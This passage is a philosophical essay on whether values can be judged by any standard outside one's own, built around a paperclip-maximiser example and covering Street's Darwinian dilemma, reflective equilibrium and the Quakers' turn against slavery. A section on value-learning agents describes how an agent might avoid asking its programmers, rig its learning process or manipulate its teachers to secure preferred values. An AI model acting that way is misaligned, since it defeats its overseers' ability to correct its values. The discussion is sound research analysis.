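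In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposes that the right act is the one everyone would want done if they were fully rational. Fully rational people would have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have made their desires coherent. Meeting these conditions could greatly change what a person wants. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. Smith is somewhat encouraged by the history of moral argument, which has often produced agreement where there was none.

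To judge the paperclip galaxy, one would ask whether all these improved agents would want it. The speaker's improved self presumably wouldn't. But the machine may already know everything about human beings, and its desires are fully coherent, since it has only one. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is true, making the machine more intelligent would only help it make more paperclips.

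Smith accepts that there are no moral facts if fully rational agents would not converge. The machine doesn't care about torture, so if it counts as fully rational, his theory implies that torture isn't wrong. It seems strange that the mere possibility of one such mind could have this effect.

Smith can deny that the machine is fully rational. In work from the 2010s, he argues that any ideal agent would want to help others use their rational capacities and to avoid interfering with them. This view is close to Korsgaard's, and the shmagent can raise the same objection to it. He could instead consult only human beings, who might well agree about the galaxy, but then the verdict depends on whom he consults. Someone who already cares about people has a reason to exclude the machine, but it is no better than the machine's reason to exclude people.

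Carlsmith worries about any account that defines the moral truth as whatever people would believe at the end of their reflection. Their reflection could veer off towards "maximize bricks!", and maximizing bricks would then be right simply because they had kept reflecting until they believed it. Parfit avoids this problem by reversing the order of explanation. He also expects people in ideal conditions to reach similar moral beliefs, but he thinks they would do so because they all recognised the same truths. If their beliefs didn't converge, he thinks it would be hard to go on believing that anyone can recognise such truths.

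### Goals that serve almost any end

Whatever an agent wants, it will probably do better with more energy, better knowledge and more ability to act. Steve Omohundro's drives, such as the drive to preserve one's goals, are predictions of this kind. In 2008 Roko proposed turning these predictions into a morality: people should adopt as terminal values the things that a large majority of agents would pursue as means. He thought this would be more objective than a list of things humans happen to enjoy.

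The standard gives odd results for the paperclip galaxy. Nearly everything the machine does on the way there counts as good, because the machine gathers energy, learns physics and builds better factories. The finished paperclips probably count as bad, since their matter is no longer available for anything else, but theatres and gardens would count as bad for the same reason. A galaxy full of unused power stations might score higher than one full of paperclips or one full of theatres and gardens.

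Yudkowsky similarly replied that travel is useful for almost any purpose, so Roko's rule seems to recommend driving a car around with no destination. He suspected that Roko had chosen values such as creativity because they were more appealing, not because they followed from the rule. One reader observed that eliminating every agent with different goals would also be useful for many ends. Roko had not included this on his list.

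Another reader questioned whether the agents agree. A pleasure maximiser and a suffering maximiser both want energy, but each wants it for herself and would prefer the other to have none. Roko answered that he meant agents considered one at a time. That preserves the agreement, but it leaves out the case of several agents together, which is the only case where anyone would need a common standard.

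Yudkowsky's main objection was that Roko had overlooked a value of his own. "How many agents would pursue this as a means?" has an objective answer once somebody has specified which agents to count, but so do "How much health is there in this region?" and the Pebblesorters' question of whether 91 is prime. Roko could easily see that a person might not care about primes, but it didn't occur to him that a person might also not care whether a goal is useful to most agents. A paperclip machine wouldn't care, and would go on treating energy as a means to paperclips.

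Roko came to accept most of this. He wrote that finding universality compelling "is itself an axiological preference" (a preference about values) and that one could in principle reject it. He still thought some goals might be objectively special, but he had begun to doubt that this mattered.

### Whether a standard has to move anyone

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) can be used to argue against all such standards. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to make one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Williams says that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, although he thinks he has. On his account, a person's reasons depend on what she could become motivated to do by deliberating soundly from her existing motivations, and not just on what she currently wants or believes. Williams counts loyalties, projects and habits of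 judgement as motivations, as well as desires.

Williams then considers Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists Owen has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of sound deliberation would make him want it. Williams thinks the family's claim is false, or at best a misleading way of saying something else.

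The critic can therefore pose a dilemma to anyone who proposes an outside standard. If the machine could come to care about the standard by deliberating soundly, something in its present motivations already supports the standard, so it isn't outside the machine's values. If the machine could not, the standard gives it no reason to act.

Parfit imagines someone who will die young, and lose many happy years, unless she takes a medicine. She knows this and has thought it over carefully, but still has no motivation to take it. Williams's view implies that she has no reason to take the medicine, but Parfit thinks she plainly does. On the realist view, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something. It can do so even when nobody responds to it, just as a truth of arithmetic holds even for someone who can't be persuaded of it.

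Williams's supporters can answer that the case persuades us because most people want to live, so we find it hard to imagine someone without that desire, even a latent one. That may be so, but it doesn't prove that someone without the desire has no reason, and Parfit came to think that he and Williams meant different things by "reason".

The first half of the dilemma is also less damaging than it sounds. Carlsmith describes friends who are realists and who think that, for any finite utopia, an enormous population of barely happy lizards would be better. They hate this conclusion and say they would "obviously" choose the utopia if they were free to, but they are trying to follow the moral truth and believe it favors the lizards. A person can therefore be moved by a standard that conflicts with nearly everything she wants, through a single general wish to do what is right. That wish is one of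 her values, but it doesn't follow that the standard is about her values, just as a scientist's love of truth can motivate her research without being its subject.

The machine has no such wish, so a realist can say that it has a reason to stop but can't expect anything she says to make it stop. Williams would deny that it has a reason at all. But in a later paper, he considers a man who treats his wife badly and can't see why he should be nicer to her. Williams writes that we may still call the man selfish, brutal or sexist without claiming that he has a reason to change. The speaker can likewise call the galaxy terrible without making any claim about the machine's reasons.

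### Evolution and the knowledge of value

If an outside standard exists, people need some way to find out what it requires. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't satisfactorily explain how people could do this. The realists she criticizes believe that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including the ones we would have after reflection.

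Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that their children's survival is worth promoting, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Street asks why people don't hold the opposite views. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and would die without passing on its tendencies. Chimpanzees seem to share some human inclinations, such as helping those who have groomed them. Street claims only that selection worked on basic tendencies to experience some acts as called for, not that anyone inherits a belief about obligations. People later put these tendencies into words and reflected on them.

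The realist then has to say how this process relates to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks that both available answers fail.

- There is no relation. Selection then pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had ended up near it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Most of our values are probably mistaken.
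- There is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths. Street considers this bad science. Caring for one's children leads to more surviving children, whether or not there is an independent truth that one should care for them, so the truth does no work in the explanation.

Reflection can't easily rescue the realist, because people reflect by testing some of their values against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

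Street concludes that realism is mistaken, not that our values are. In her view, truths about value depend in some way on the attitudes of those who value things. She accepts the consequences of this, and in a 2009 paper she defends the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, provided that his attitudes really are coherent. The same defence would presumably apply to the paperclip machine.

She also says her argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* examines her hypothesis and a similar one from Richard Joyce, and finds both doubtful on empirical and theoretical grounds. But the philosophical problem would remain if the details were different, since culture or upbringing could have pushed people's values away from the truth just as well.

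This argument may not help the critic from the opening section because, as Kahane points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, arguments of this type presuppose objective values. If the speaker's verdict only reports her own disapproval, as the critic claims, then there is no independent truth that evolution could have led her to get wrong, and the origin of her disapproval can't make the report false.

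### What one can show without assuming any values

Realists have often replied to Street by citing evolved beliefs that they take to be true. Parfit writes that pain is bad and that we have reasons to promote the survival of our children, so these evolved beliefs are true. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good, which would explain why creatures that evolved to value survival are roughly right about value. Ronald Dworkin is content to call the match between our evolved beliefs and the truth luck. Street considers such replies "trivially question-begging", since they rely on the beliefs she has called into question.

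*Darwin and moral realism* does not rest its whole case on such a belief. It takes a normative claim and argues that if the claim is true, realists can accept Street's first answer, and if it is false, they can accept her second. Either way, it concludes, her dilemma gives realists no new reason for doubt.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova agrees with Street that the simple reply looks suspicious. A person who answers all contrary evidence by repeating that she is right is not considering the evidence. But Vavova argues that if nobody may assume anything about value, Street can't make her case either. Vavova distinguishes two arguments that are easily confused.

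One argument is that we should give up our values because we have no good reason, independent of those values, to think they are true. Requiring independent reasons seems reasonable in some cases. If you learned that a hypnotist had planted your belief that Hayes was the twentieth president of the United States, you would want other evidence for it. But if the requirement applied to all our beliefs at once, we could not trust our senses, because we can't check them without using them. We would then have to reject everything people have learned through their senses, including the theory of evolution. Evolution also has no special role in the argument.

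The other argument is that evolution gives us good reason to think our values are mistaken. This one does depend on the biology, and Vavova thinks debunkers should make it. It requires the very plausible premise that the values selection favours differ from the true ones. For example, racism is wrong, and it may have evolved because distrusting people who looked different was once useful. But the claim that racism is wrong is a moral judgement, and without it the example doesn't show that selection gave anyone mistaken values.

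Street therefore faces a dilemma of her own. If people may rely on some of their moral beliefs, they can say that pain is bad and survival is good, and evolution's influence on their values starts to look reassuring. If they may rely on none, then for all anyone knows morality consists of doing whatever helps one's genes, in which case natural selection would have been very good at giving people true moral beliefs. Vavova doesn't think morality is like that, but she argues that someone who has set aside every moral belief can't rule it out, and so can't work out how likely their values are to be mistaken.

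A still more ambitious version would debunk beliefs about what we have reason to believe. For example, all the tigers that people have met ate meat, and we take this as a reason to expect the next one to eat meat too. Natural selection explains why we reason this way, since ancestors who didn't would have been eaten. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which most people find much harder to give up. Vavova adds that an argument against our beliefs about reasons would undermine itself, because we would need those beliefs to recognize that it gave us a reason to distrust them.

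She draws a general rule from this: the more beliefs an argument is meant to debunk, the weaker it can be. Studies have found that people prefer job applicants with stereotypically white names to applicants with stereotypically black names and otherwise identical CVs. This gives employers good reason to distrust their rankings, because their many other beliefs, including that names don't matter, let them see that something has gone wrong.

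The rule also applies to disagreement. If you disagree with Anne about abortion but agree with her on nearly every other moral question, her view should trouble you. The view of Clarisse, a psychopath who disagrees with you on every moral question, should trouble you much less, because you and she share no moral beliefs that could be used to show you had made a mistake. The paperclip machine is a more extreme case than Clarisse. If Vavova is right, its approval of the galaxy is hardly any evidence against the speaker's verdict, and objections from people who share most of the speaker's values deserve much more attention.

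Even if Vavova shows that evolution gives us no reason to think we are wrong, she has not shown that we are right. Her reply may also rule out doubts that are justified. If the speaker learns that somebody gave her a drug last night that reset her moral convictions at random, she should surely trust them less, even if she has no untouched convictions to compare them with. Critics of Vavova have objected that people must be able to learn of such general damage. Street could say that natural selection is like the drug, and that there are so many coherent sets of values that nobody should expect to have been given the true one. Vavova accepts that it may be legitimate to ask why our values would happen to be the true ones, but she thinks this is an old sceptical problem that would arise even if Darwin had been wrong.

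Thomas Nagel accepts much of Street's reasoning but keeps realism. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he agrees that realism conflicts with a Darwinian account of moral judgement, and infers that the Darwinian account must be incomplete. He is more confident that pain is really bad than that natural selection explains why people think so. Few biologists would agree, but Street's argument shows only that the two views conflict, and deciding which to give up takes a further judgement.

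### Discarding every value

*Could Anything Be Right?* describes Yudkowsky's attempt in 1999 to set aside all his values. He believed he knew nothing about morality, because evolution had built his intuitions and he saw no reason to trust evolution. For all he knew, morality might require the extermination of the human species, in which case he thought he should not resist. He hoped a superintelligent machine with no preconceptions, which he later called a "ghost of perfect emptiness", would work out what morality required.

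He now thinks the position was incoherent. If someone believes that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds, it is doubtful that he has any beliefs about beavers, and the same doubt applies to a person with no true beliefs about morality. The empty machine had the same problem, because it needed a procedure for moral reasoning that could be expected to work better than a Ouija board, and its designer, who claimed to know nothing, couldn't supply one. His original suspicion, that evolution is a poor source of morals, was also a moral intuition of the kind he had thrown out.

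Yudkowsky thinks it is sensible to say "I don't know what morality is, but I'll know it when I see it," much as it is sensible to examine induction with the mind one has. A proof in probability theory may persuade a scientist to change her mind about what counts as evidence, but only because of something already in her mind that makes the proof persuasive to her.

One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had confused two worries, whether anyone can know what is right and whether what is right is arbitrary. On this view, a starting point found in human DNA might be as arbitrary as a command found on a stone tablet. This seems correct. The essay shows that a person who has discarded all her values can't find her way back to morality, but it doesn't show that the values she discarded were good.

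Another commenter compared moral inquiry to repairing a ship at sea. The crew can replace any plank, but they need the others to stand on while they do it.

### Judging ethics from inside

Dworkin and Nagel both believe in objective moral truth but deny that there is any neutral position from which to judge ethics. They therefore reject the inference that, without such a position, there is no objective moral truth to know.

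In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Dworkin discusses a philosopher who claims to stand outside morality and to report, without taking sides, that no act is really wrong. This implies that people who torture do nothing really wrong, which Dworkin thinks is just what a moral defender of torture would say. The philosopher has therefore joined the moral debate and needs moral arguments to win it. Anyone who says that torture is objectively wrong has joined it too. On Dworkin's view, she is mostly repeating with emphasis that torture is wrong and would be wrong whatever people thought, and she supports this in the ordinary way, by talking about what torture does.

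Nagel defends a similar position in *The Last Word* (1997). Someone can explain a moral conviction by its history, for example by saying that the speaker objects to the galaxy because of her upbringing. The speaker can then ask whether she should still object. The explanation doesn't answer that question, so she has to think about the galaxy and about what matters. She may decide that her upbringing misled her, but she will need a moral reason for that conclusion. Nagel argues that logic is similar, since a person who doubts a rule of inference has to use other rules to state the doubt and draw conclusions from it.

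Other realists think that Dworkin dismisses a real question. Enoch believes that what reality contains is a substantive question beyond any moral debate, and that realists should give an account of it. But he too argues for his view partly from a moral premise. Street, who denies that there are moral truths independent of all attitudes, agrees that people can evaluate their values only by using some of them. Both sides therefore accept the critic's observation that the speaker is using her own values. This observation doesn't show whether an outside standard exists, because people would have to rely on their values either way.

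Judging values by one's own values is usually compared to checking arithmetic. A person can check a sum only by doing more arithmetic, yet nobody concludes that the answer is up to her. The comparison is imperfect because a machine built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it got its sums wrong, but not necessarily if it had bad values.

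## How a value system can find fault with itself

People often discover that some of their own values are mistaken, using only the values they already have. Two of a person's values may conflict, or one may rest on a false belief. She may also have values about which values to have, and find that she holds one she would rather not have. The speaker who condemns the paperclip galaxy can therefore check the values she judges it by, as well as her facts about it.

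### Repairs at sea

From 1913 onwards, the philosopher Otto Neurath several times compared inquiry to repairing a ship at sea. The sailors can never dock, so they could eventually replace every beam, but never all of them at once. Neurath contrasted this with Descartes, who wanted to discard existing beliefs and start again from the foundations.

Nelson Goodman described a similar method for logic. People test a rule of inference against the inferences they accept, and they test an inference against their rules. When the two conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. In his version, people start from their considered judgements, which are roughly the ones they make calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer. They then adjust these judgements and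 their general principles until the two fit.

Suppose the speaker believes that a world is better the more pleasure it contains. She also believes that a galaxy in which one mind replays the same blissful hour forever would be a waste. If replaying that hour produces more pleasure than anything else could, she can't keep both beliefs. She might decide that variety matters as well as pleasure. Or she might realize that she dislikes the galaxy only because she imagines being bored there, which the mind never is, and drop her objection. Either way, she has found an error in one of her beliefs using only her other beliefs.

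Norman Daniels includes scientific and philosophical theories among the things that have to fit together. For example, the speaker might learn why repetition repels people, and so trust her own reaction either more or less.

### How the Quakers turned against slavery

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a protest against slavery to their local Quaker meeting. They recalled how passengers at sea dreaded strange ships, fearing that Turks would capture them and sell them as slaves, and asked how it was any better for Christians to do this to Africans. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, which every Quaker accepted, including those who owned slaves. The higher meetings thought the matter too weighty to decide and took no action.

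In the 1740s John Woolman, a young shop clerk in New Jersey, wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman on his employer's orders. It troubled him so much that he told both his employer and the buyer that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. He later travelled among slaveholding Quakers to argue with them. Some told him that wars in Africa made life there so wretched that it was a kindness to take people away. This defence depended partly on facts about Africa, so evidence could count against it. Another Quaker, Anthony Benezet, collected travellers' and traders' accounts that described prosperous African societies and showed that European demand for slaves was encouraging wars and kidnapping.

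Woolman also asked why his hosts found such weak arguments convincing, and concluded that they loved ease and profit. His hosts would have agreed that people shouldn't base their moral views on what profits them, so by their own standards they had reason to distrust their opinion of slavery. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting acted against members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel members who refused to free their slaves.

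Nobody in this story needed a new fundamental value, but the old values did not determine the outcome. A slaveholder could also have made his views consistent by deciding that the rule about treating others well did not cover Africans, as many Christians did. Woolman had to make a further moral judgement to see this as an excuse and not a correction. His side also took 88 years to prevail among people who had accepted its main premise from the start.

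### Uncertainty about one's own values

One way to describe Woolman's hosts is that they didn't know what their own considered values were. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, designed an agent with this kind of uncertainty. Instead of one utility function it has several candidates, and it gives each a probability that changes as it learns more. It chooses the action with the highest value on this formula:

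Value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ u(h) · P(u | h)

Here h is a possible history of the world, and P(h | a) is its probability if the agent does a. The second sum scores the history by each candidate function u, weighted by the probability that u is correct given everything that happens in h. For a person, the "correct" function can be the one that expresses her considered values, so the formula doesn't presuppose moral realism.

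Suppose someone must decide whether to leave a planet wild or settle it. She thinks her considered values are equally likely to favour either option. If they favour wilderness, leaving the planet wild is worth 10 and settling it is worth 0. If they favour settlement, these scores are reversed. She can act now, find out which option her considered values favour before acting, or take a pill that will convince her that she favours wilderness.

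| Plan | Worth if she really favours wilderness | Worth if she really favours settlement | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do x now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Learn the answer, then act on it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the pill, then do x | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Learning the answer is worth 5 more than acting now, so she should be willing to give up as much as 5 to learn it. Taking the pill adds no value, because although it would make her certain that leaving the planet wild was worth 10, her current function still allows for the even chance that it is worth nothing to her. She can therefore judge the future by her present values and still be eager to revise her opinion of what they are. The gardener that refused to swap goals was turning down a different offer, since the swap would have replaced its goal without helping it learn anything about the goal it had.

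The example assumes that 10 on one hypothesis is worth as much as 10 on the other. The two functions don't guarantee this, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. If someone multiplied every score on the settlement hypothesis by 100, the expected value would be 500 for settling the planet now, 505 for learning first, and 5 for taking the pill. The person's evidence about her values would be the same, but she would have little reason to go on reflecting. Before she can weigh her hypotheses, she has to make a value judgement about how much is at stake on each.

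### Who decides what counts as learning

The pill is worth only 5 because taking it doesn't change P(u | h), the probability of each candidate given what has happened. The designer had to write the rule so that this holds. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent specified in *Learning What to Value* weighs each future by the probabilities that would hold if that future came about. If the rule treated the conviction produced by a pill as evidence, wilderness would count as certainly right in every future containing the pill, and the agent would score those futures at 10 and value the pill as much as finding out.

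Even an agent that ignores pills may have reasons to avoid the truth. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that thinks morality is equally likely to require baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing people is right.

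If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will end up with either one cake or three deaths, whichever the answer favours. These outcomes are then worth 1 and 3, which average 2, so it should ask. But suppose its designers carelessly make it score every outcome by its present half-and-half opinion, even after it has heard the answer. The cake then scores 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, which average 1, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong warns that this mistake is easy to make without noticing, and criticises Dewey's paper for sometimes failing to distinguish worlds that the agent can't tell apart.

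That correction doesn't fix the second version of the problem. The agent has worked out that its programmers would say "cake", but until they say it, the agent still considers cake and death equally likely to be right. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. Keeping quiet leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 by its present opinion, so it keeps quiet. Similarly, a person who suspects that visiting a slaughterhouse would turn her against eating meat may stay away so that she can remain unsure. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, the agent would have accepted a loss to get the answer it wanted.

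Armstrong proposes a requirement called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it now gives each candidate function must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give it later. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore already believe "cake", so it gains nothing by not asking. He then shows that this isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It would not want to hear that the right option is the harder one, because that would cut its expected value from 1.5 to 1. Yet this news would leave cake and death equally probable overall. The requirement therefore has to hold given any fact, and he admits that this may be too strict to be useful.

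An agent that can influence its teachers has many ways to get the answer it wants. It could choose whom to consult, wait until they are tired, or ask a leading question. People also react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever case suits its purpose.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can push it in a chosen direction. An agent with a riggable process may accept a result that is certain to be worse by every candidate reward function, just to steer what it learns. The paper concludes that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Human reflection seems to be such a process, since people revise their views about what counts as a good reason as they reflect. They also choose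 their books, friends and experiences, often with some idea of how these will affect their opinions.

### The true self

People often separate learning from distortion by appealing to a true self. Friends may say that someone who stops drinking has become who she really was, but that she isn't herself if she starts. If there were facts about the true self that didn't depend on anyone's values, they might settle which changes count as discoveries.

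Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested how people make these judgements. In their first study, 130 participants read about someone who differed from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed for the better or for the worse. The stories included a deadbeat father and a jerk boyfriend. Participants said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute the new behaviour to the true self when the change was for the better.

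In this study the researchers decided which changes were good. Their second study, with 201 participants, used changes that liberals and conservatives would judge differently. Each group tended to think that changes towards its own values reflected a person's true self, so observers could disagree about whether the same change was self-discovery.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The table gives each effect's size as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers the effect accounts for after setting other factors aside.

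| Effect on true-self judgements | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, when participants chose between selves | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good or bad change, when participants gave ratings | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect shrank, as Lee and Feldman had expected of such a large result from a small sample. The political effect had been barely detectable but was now large. They had changed the rating scale and some of the stories, and had let participants describe themselves as independent or something else, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Participants were also slightly more likely to see the true self in changes they thought society approved of, though one might have expected the opposite.

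The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe on the real case of Mark Pierpont, a follower of the ex-gay movement, which urges gay Christians to give up homosexuality. Knobe expects people who think a gay life is valuable to find Pierpont's real self in his desires, and people who think otherwise to disagree. The blogger Noah Millman objects that both the desires and the wish to suppress them came from Pierpont, and that his real self was the one in conflict.

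Observers may still be right. A man who stops neglecting his children, for example, may well have come closer to his considered values. But an observer who praises the change because it reveals his true self has probably used her own values to decide that it does, so she can't offer his true self as independent support for those values.

### Starting in the wrong place

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person who sincerely and calmly judges that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, bringing all his principles into line with this judgement, and his conclusion would still be unreasonable. A defender of the method could insist that people start only from judgements they have good reason to hold. Kelly and McGrath reply that the important step would then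 be arriving at those judgements, which people would have to do before applying the method, and that the method doesn't explain how they do it.

Dewey's agent has a more severe version of the same limitation. If it assigns a candidate function zero probability, or its designers leave that function off the list, ordinary evidence cannot raise the probability. Even an agent that is very uncertain about which of its candidates is right may be unable to discover that the right one is missing.

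The philosopher Allan Gibbard described an extreme case, a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer and whose attitudes are perfectly coherent. Every fact he learns about pain helps him cause more of it, and he has no kinder value that could lead him, on reflection, to reject this one. Street accepts that by her own theory such a man would have reason to torture people, but she denies that this is as shocking as it sounds. The historical Caligula was a human being, and almost certainly had other attachments that conflicted with his cruelty. Someone with no such attachments would be more like an alien, and people could fight him or lock him up without first proving that he had made a mistake.

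That is a reasonable answer about Caligula, but if he could be coherent and terrible, perhaps the speaker could be too. Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007) that she can't think so if Blackburn's expressivism is right. Blackburn had said that to think "I may be wrong about this" is to think that some improvement in one's outlook, such as more information or sympathy, would change one's mind. But a moral belief could be so deep that no change its holder would regard as an improvement could dislodge it.

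Another person could have a belief that would survive every change he regards as an improvement and still be wrong, because those changes may not be improvements. But if the speaker has such a belief, on this account she apparently can't be wrong, since nothing she would regard as an improvement would change her mind. She would know in advance that she was safe from an error everyone else can make. Egan thinks this is unacceptably smug, and it would be strange if the meaning of moral words gave each of us such a privilege.

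Blackburn denied that his view has this consequence. He argued that a change can be an improvement even if the speaker would not now recognise it as one. She can worry that she is complacent, or that her ideas about what would improve her are defective. If they are, a better person might reject a belief that she could never give up. Michael Ridge and others have since looked for further ways an expressivist could make sense of this doubt.

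Blackburn's reply seems to succeed as an account of what the speaker can coherently think. The speaker has met people with settled, consistent and mistaken views, and she has no special reason to suppose that she is unlike them. But the reply can't give her a way to find the mistake. If no change she would welcome would correct the error, she can only admit that it is possible. The charge is harder to answer for anyone who says that what is good for her to pursue just is whatever her considered values favour, because on that view those values can't be wrong.

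### Which improved self to consult

Carlsmith doubts that reflection would lead a person to a single set of values, though talk of her considered values also suggests it would. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something for which present-day humans have no concept. They probably aren't conscious, and the closest comparison this being can offer is happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this being, but he can't tell whether it would have shown him something precious or merely turned him into an alien.

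The same difficulty arises in less exotic cases. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would change her this way may wonder whether a fully informed version of herself should have read it. She now sees the change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would see it as insight. The order in which she reads and experiences things may also affect what she values, so two versions of her with all the same information could still want different things.

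Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out the right process and finds problems with each.

- She could look for a process that is best whatever her attitudes are. Full information is the most natural candidate, but information won't tell her how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.
- She could use the process she now favours. But she may be torn between several, and she may also be making a mistake about which to favour.
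- She could use the process that her improved self would favour. But she can't identify that self until she has chosen a process, and a process that turned her into a paperclip maximizer could easily leave her grateful for it.

Carlsmith thinks the idea still has some use. Few of his possible improved selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about the mirrors. Likewise, the speaker could find that nearly all the improved selves she takes seriously reject the paperclip galaxy but disagree about which inhabited galaxy would be best. Her rejection of the paperclip galaxy would then be much more secure than her view of the best one. Where those selves disagree, he thinks she has to choose which of them to listen to, and that the choice partly makes her who she is rather than only revealing it.

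### C. S. Lewis and the judge on trial

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that cultures throughout history have recognised much the same morality, which he called the Tao, and that it is "the sole source of all value judgements". In his view, a reformer who rejects the Tao and proposes a new system is keeping one piece of it and using that piece against the rest. Lewis thought that only people who have absorbed the spirit of the Tao can legitimately extend or amend it.

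Carlsmith observes that it isn't clear how much C. S. Lewis's position is meant to rule out. It may mean only that moral argument has to give existing moral convictions some provisional weight. That is compatible with Neurath's picture of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, and with Woolman's use of one part of his tradition to condemn another. But Lewis sometimes writes as if traditional morality, which he calls the Tao, had absolute authority as a whole, and then some parts of it could never be replaced. He could describe the Quakers' turn against slavery as growth in the spirit of the Tao. However, their slaveholding opponents could have said the same of their own reading of scripture, so someone would still have had to judge which side had understood that spirit.

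C. S. Lewis combined this view with moral realism, since he thought the Tao was objectively true. Street accepts it but rejects realism, so one can hold the view without being a realist.

C. S. Lewis thought that giving up moral realism would mean losing something important. In his view, a teacher who believes in the Tao, his term for objective moral truth, passes on what he has received, like a grown bird teaching young ones to fly, while a teacher who doesn't can only shape his pupils to suit his own purposes, as a poultry-keeper does. Carlsmith, who leans against realism, admits that this is a difficulty. If teacher and pupil have no moral truth to discover together, it is harder to distinguish moral argument from propaganda. He doesn't have a complete answer, but he thinks people can still care about whether the pupil consents, whether she understands what she is getting into, and how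 the influence works. He is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but very unhappy for them to do it by adjusting his neurons. He adds that even if a morality were true, that would not make it acceptable to force people's brains into agreement with it.

C. S. Lewis's last argument concerns people powerful enough to decide what later generations will value. He argues that duty cannot guide them ("Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge") because they must also decide whether anyone should go on having a sense of duty.

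Carlsmith argues that we can judge a future world by our present values without circularity. Someone with the power to change her own values could ask whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty, and refuse because the change would lead to a world with more cruelty and less joy. C. S. Lewis would object that she was using her love of joy to judge itself. Carlsmith notes that, strictly speaking, she would be using her present love of joy to judge between two attitudes she might have in future. Her love of joy could also lead her to find fault with her present values. If she found that she took some pleasure in other people's humiliation, it would give her a reason to get rid of that pleasure.

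## Choosing for a future self who will have other values

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse her consent if he ever asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age he changes his mind, says he releases her from the promise, and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

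In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that the wife could plausibly refuse her husband's later request. Most people think that anyone of sound mind can release others from promises made to them, and the husband is neither drunk nor confused. His wife can consider herself still bound only if, in some sense, the man now asking is not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks this makes sense because, in his view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken gradually.

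Simon Beck replies in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that if the young Russian and his older self are different selves, the young one has given away somebody else's inheritance. On Parfit's account, one self's promise can't bind another. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by her promise. And if her husband's change of heart counts as a death, she is now his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

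Beck's objection makes it hard to treat the two men simply as two people. But one man with two sets of values still has to decide which set to act on. The young man faces that decision before his wife does, because he must choose whether to sign, knowing what he will want later.

### What each rule tells him to do

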